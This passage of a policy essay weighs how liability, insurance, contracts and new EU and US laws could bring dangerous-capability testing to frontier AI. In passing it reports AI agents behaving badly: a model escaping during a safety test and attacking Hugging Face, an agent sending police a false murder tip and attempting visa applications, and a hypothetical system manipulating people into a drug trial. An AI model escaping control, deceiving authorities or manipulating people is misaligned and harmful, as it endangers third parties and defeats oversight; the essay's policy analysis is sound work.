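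Proving cause was also harder than it now looks. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic discovered this months later by searching old logs. A victim without access to such logs might never identify the developer.

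The Hugging Face attack is hard to use as evidence for the imagined history, because it happened during a safety test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Without such tests, this attack would not have happened. But developers would still have used the same models for research and programming, while knowing less about what the models could do, so an escape at about the same time or a little later is plausible.

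Liability would have taken an estimated seven to fifteen years to bring testing to frontier AI, allowing four to six years for a damaging escape and a suit, two to six for a ruling and one to three for a response. The tests would check whether a model stays within its limits, but might not check what harm it could do if it escaped.

### Catastrophes

Nobody can sue a developer just because its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A lawsuit requires an injury, and the first injury might be an epidemic, for which the developer would owe far more than it could pay. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer facing a ruinous judgment may take larger risks, because only a very profitable new model could save it.

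Companies also judge the danger of their own models, and some will misjudge it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a "winner's curse", in which the companies most eager to release models are also the most prone to underestimate the risk. The problem would be worse if the industry had no dangerous capability evaluations, because companies would have less evidence to correct their optimism.

Other lawsuits could indirectly lead to some of these tests. A developer that measured hacking ability because it feared claims from businesses would also learn something about attacks on power grids. Biological weapons have no smaller, more common version that regularly produces plaintiffs, so it seems more likely than not that liability alone would not have made tests for them routine before a catastrophe. There is no sensible upper limit on how long that would have taken.

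The table gives the estimates in years. Only the two years for the first suit over harm to users come from an actual event.

| Kind of harm | First traced injury and suit | Ruling that worries the industry | Routine tests at leading developers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to users | 2 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–3 | 3–6 |
| Criminal misuse | 3–7 | 3–8 | 1–4 | 7–19 |
| Escaped agents | 4–6 | 2–6 | 1–3 | 7–15 |
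| Catastrophes | possibly the catastrophe itself | unknown | unknown | no upper limit |

Adding up the shortest and longest times for each step gives too wide a range for the total, because the steps are unlikely to all go quickly or all go slowly in the same case. Companies may also start testing before a ruling. But the range for each step could be wrong, particularly for rulings on misuse, where courts have decided almost nothing.

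### The pace of AI

A ten-year lag would be short compared with those in earlier industries, but very long for AI. In November 2026 METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which mostly involve software. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, time horizons would double about 33 times in ten years, and 10 to 20 times even in the three-to-six-year lag for harm to users.

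The trend may not last. Thirty-three doublings would multiply the time horizon about ten billion times, from the 27 hours that METR reported for the best public models to some 30 million years of work. Nobody could time a person on a task that long. Progress also depends on spending on chips and electricity, which cannot keep growing at the same rate forever, although AI could offset a slowdown by speeding up research. Even if the doubling time lengthened to a year, ten doublings in a decade would still increase the time horizon about a thousandfold.

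Delay matters less for some tests than for others. A test of how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager will probably remain useful for later models, even if it needs updating. But the danger from hacking or biological weapons grows with a model's ability, so a test that arrives ten years late may come too late for developers to prepare safeguards. Van der Merwe and colleagues see an advantage in liability because a court can apply the duty of reasonable care to new technology without waiting for a regulator to rewrite its rules. However, the court can do so only after somebody has been hurt, and the company may have retired the model years before the case is decided.

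### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks stronger liability could do much of what regulation is supposed to do. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Courts treat such activities as abnormally dangerous and hold those who engage in them strictly liable.

Weil objects that courts examine too little in negligence cases. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. If a developer runs all the standard tests and someone still uses its model for a huge scam, the developer will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would fail. Under strict liability it would pay, so it would have a reason to invent better tests, or to delay a model that no existing test could show to be safe.

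Strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it owns, so Weil would add punitive damages for near misses. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might manipulate people into taking part, and some might suffer terrible side effects. The same tendency to deceive could have led to a much larger disaster in a more capable system. Weil would make the company pay for the victims' injuries and also for the risk of that larger disaster.

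Weil's scheme depends on how common near misses are. If a company can pay at most A, and there are n near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe that costs up to n × A. If a disaster kills a million people and each death is valued at $10 million, the harm is $10 trillion. For a company that can pay $10 billion, the scheme then needs 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. With only ten, it covers $100 billion, or 1% of the harm. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as the FDA approves drugs.

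American law would also have to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above about nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. A near miss that did $1 million of harm could therefore cost the developer a total of about $10 million, rather than the billions that the formula requires. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened. Weil says that this calls for better methods of evaluating models. In a world without voluntary testing, liability would have to produce those methods.

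Judges could in principle adopt strict liability for AI without a new statute. The idea won support after the agent incidents of 2026, and Porcaro argued for it within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. But courts have been reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities that carry strict liability, and they usually do not apply this kind of liability to objects the maker has already sold.

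### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence and regulation

Ramakrishnan thinks that Weil underestimates negligence. A court can find that releasing a product was itself careless, however well the company handled the details. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to use. A jury could find the same of an AI model. Ramakrishnan also thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it told jurors it could not predict or prevent its model's behaviour.

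A company's lawyers also have a better argument for testing under negligence than under strict liability. They can tell managers that following or exceeding the best testing practices may save the company after a disaster. Under strict liability, the tests would lower the chance of a disaster but would not help in court afterwards. This advantage depends on there being good practices to follow, and the first developer to pay for a test could not be sure a jury would find it good enough.

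Ramakrishnan would make it easier for victims to prove negligence. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as encouraging a user to kill himself, the jury could infer that the developer was negligent without hearing from an expert. Victims who cannot find or afford an expert could still sue. They might also investigate the company's testing less thoroughly, although early plaintiffs have had good reason to examine it closely because proof of serious misconduct can raise damages.

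Some of Ramakrishnan's suggestions for legislators would directly encourage testing. A developer that caused harm could owe extra damages if it had not hired independent evaluators, or if it had skipped a precaution that a comparable rival used. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for the same failures. Penalizing developers for skipping a rival's precaution could spread a test quickly once one company had adopted it, but it would also give every developer a reason to hope that its rivals adopt nothing new.

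Ramakrishnan doubts that even these changes would be enough, because the most urgent task is to discover dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that building on tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging, so he wants regulation as well.

### Ball's case for contracts

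In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball calls the expansion of American product liability a failure that drove up insurance premiums, made some vaccines and public services scarcer and paid a few lucky plaintiffs. He cites the weedkiller Roundup, which American regulators rated unlikely to cause cancer. Lawsuits over it have still cost its maker more than $10 billion. On this view, lawsuits may lead AI companies to guard against whatever frightens juries instead of the worst dangers. Ball admits that the evidence on how many lives strict liability saved is mixed.

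Ball's alternative is to let AI companies and their business customers divide the risk by contract. AI systems could negotiate the terms for each use, giving a florist generous cover and a hospital stricter conditions. Companies that joined the system would be protected from tort claims. Such contracts could encourage testing without any injury or lawsuit, because a customer deciding how much risk to accept would want to know how often the model fails. Ball would also require developers to publish basic safety information, and he hopes a market of independent evaluators would form around the contracts.

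The contracts' weak point is harm to third parties, who never signed them. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for third parties, but the two companies negotiating them would have little reason to be generous. A reader who replied to the essay noted that a bystander would accept such terms only if she knew what she could claim without them. Ball also concedes that contracts would not suit catastrophic risks, which liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent. He would consider a shared insurance scheme or technical standards for those risks.

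Ball also discusses two compromises. Developers could accept a regulator in return for limits on their liability, or they could earn protection from suits by following industry best practices. The second would encourage companies to run any test listed as a best practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that it would discourage tests not yet listed, which is a serious drawback while the science of evaluation is still young.

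### Insurance

Insurers could shorten the lag because they have to judge a risk before anyone is hurt. But unlike the fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories, an AI company's liability insurer pays only when a victim has a good claim, so it would care most about harms that courts already compensate.

So far some insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. A developer without cover saves the full amount of any claim that a test prevents, which gives a rich company more reason to test. Ordinary businesses whose policies no longer cover a chatbot's mistakes may also ask its developer for test results or for a promise to pay any resulting claims.

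Other insurers are trying to sell cover together with tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, has published a standard for AI agents and links its insurance to audits against that standard. This is close to what Underwriters Laboratories did for electrical goods in the 1890s. The scheme is aimed at businesses that sell or use AI agents, so it is more likely to produce tests for faulty advice and leaked data than for biological weapons.

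Compulsory insurance would have a stronger effect. If developers needed insurance to release a model, insurers could refuse to cover them until they had run certain tests. Testing could begin within a year or two of the law, without waiting for an injury or a court ruling. Congress made insurance compulsory for nuclear power in 1957 and also capped liability. Weil opposes such a cap for AI because it would remove the incentive to prevent harm above the limit.

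Insurers would want a limit of their own, though, and they have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price. They might ask for thorough evaluations, or charge every developer the same high premium. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some scholars think insurers' power to improve customers' behaviour is often overstated. Requiring insurance would also be close to mandating testing, with insurers in place of regulators.

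### New liability laws

American courts have not settled whether software is a product, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats it as one. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says the rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive's introductory text, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers but excludes free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

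Under the directive, victims will not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. When technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that a product was defective or that it caused the harm. These rules deal with several of the obstacles above. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which American negligence law often does not.

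The directive's reach is limited, however. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money that the agent loses. Most victims of fraud and most hacked businesses will therefore gain little. The directive also doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally, because they haven't reached the market. It could bring tests for harm to users forward by about a year, including outside Europe if developers sell the same models everywhere. It would hardly change the other estimates.

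The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that one Green member wants liability to cover AI testing and development as well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks autonomously.

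American states have made smaller changes. California bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and lets people sue over some injuries from companion chatbots. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people bring federal claims against AI developers based on product liability principles. They would not have to argue over whether software is a product, so the Act would mainly help injured users.

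The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to a December 2026 report in Transformer, an AI policy publication. A company in Hugging Face's position would then have a clearer claim, which could save much of the two to six years allowed for a ruling on escaped agents. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so if it became law, nobody could observe how long liability alone would have taken to bring in the tests.
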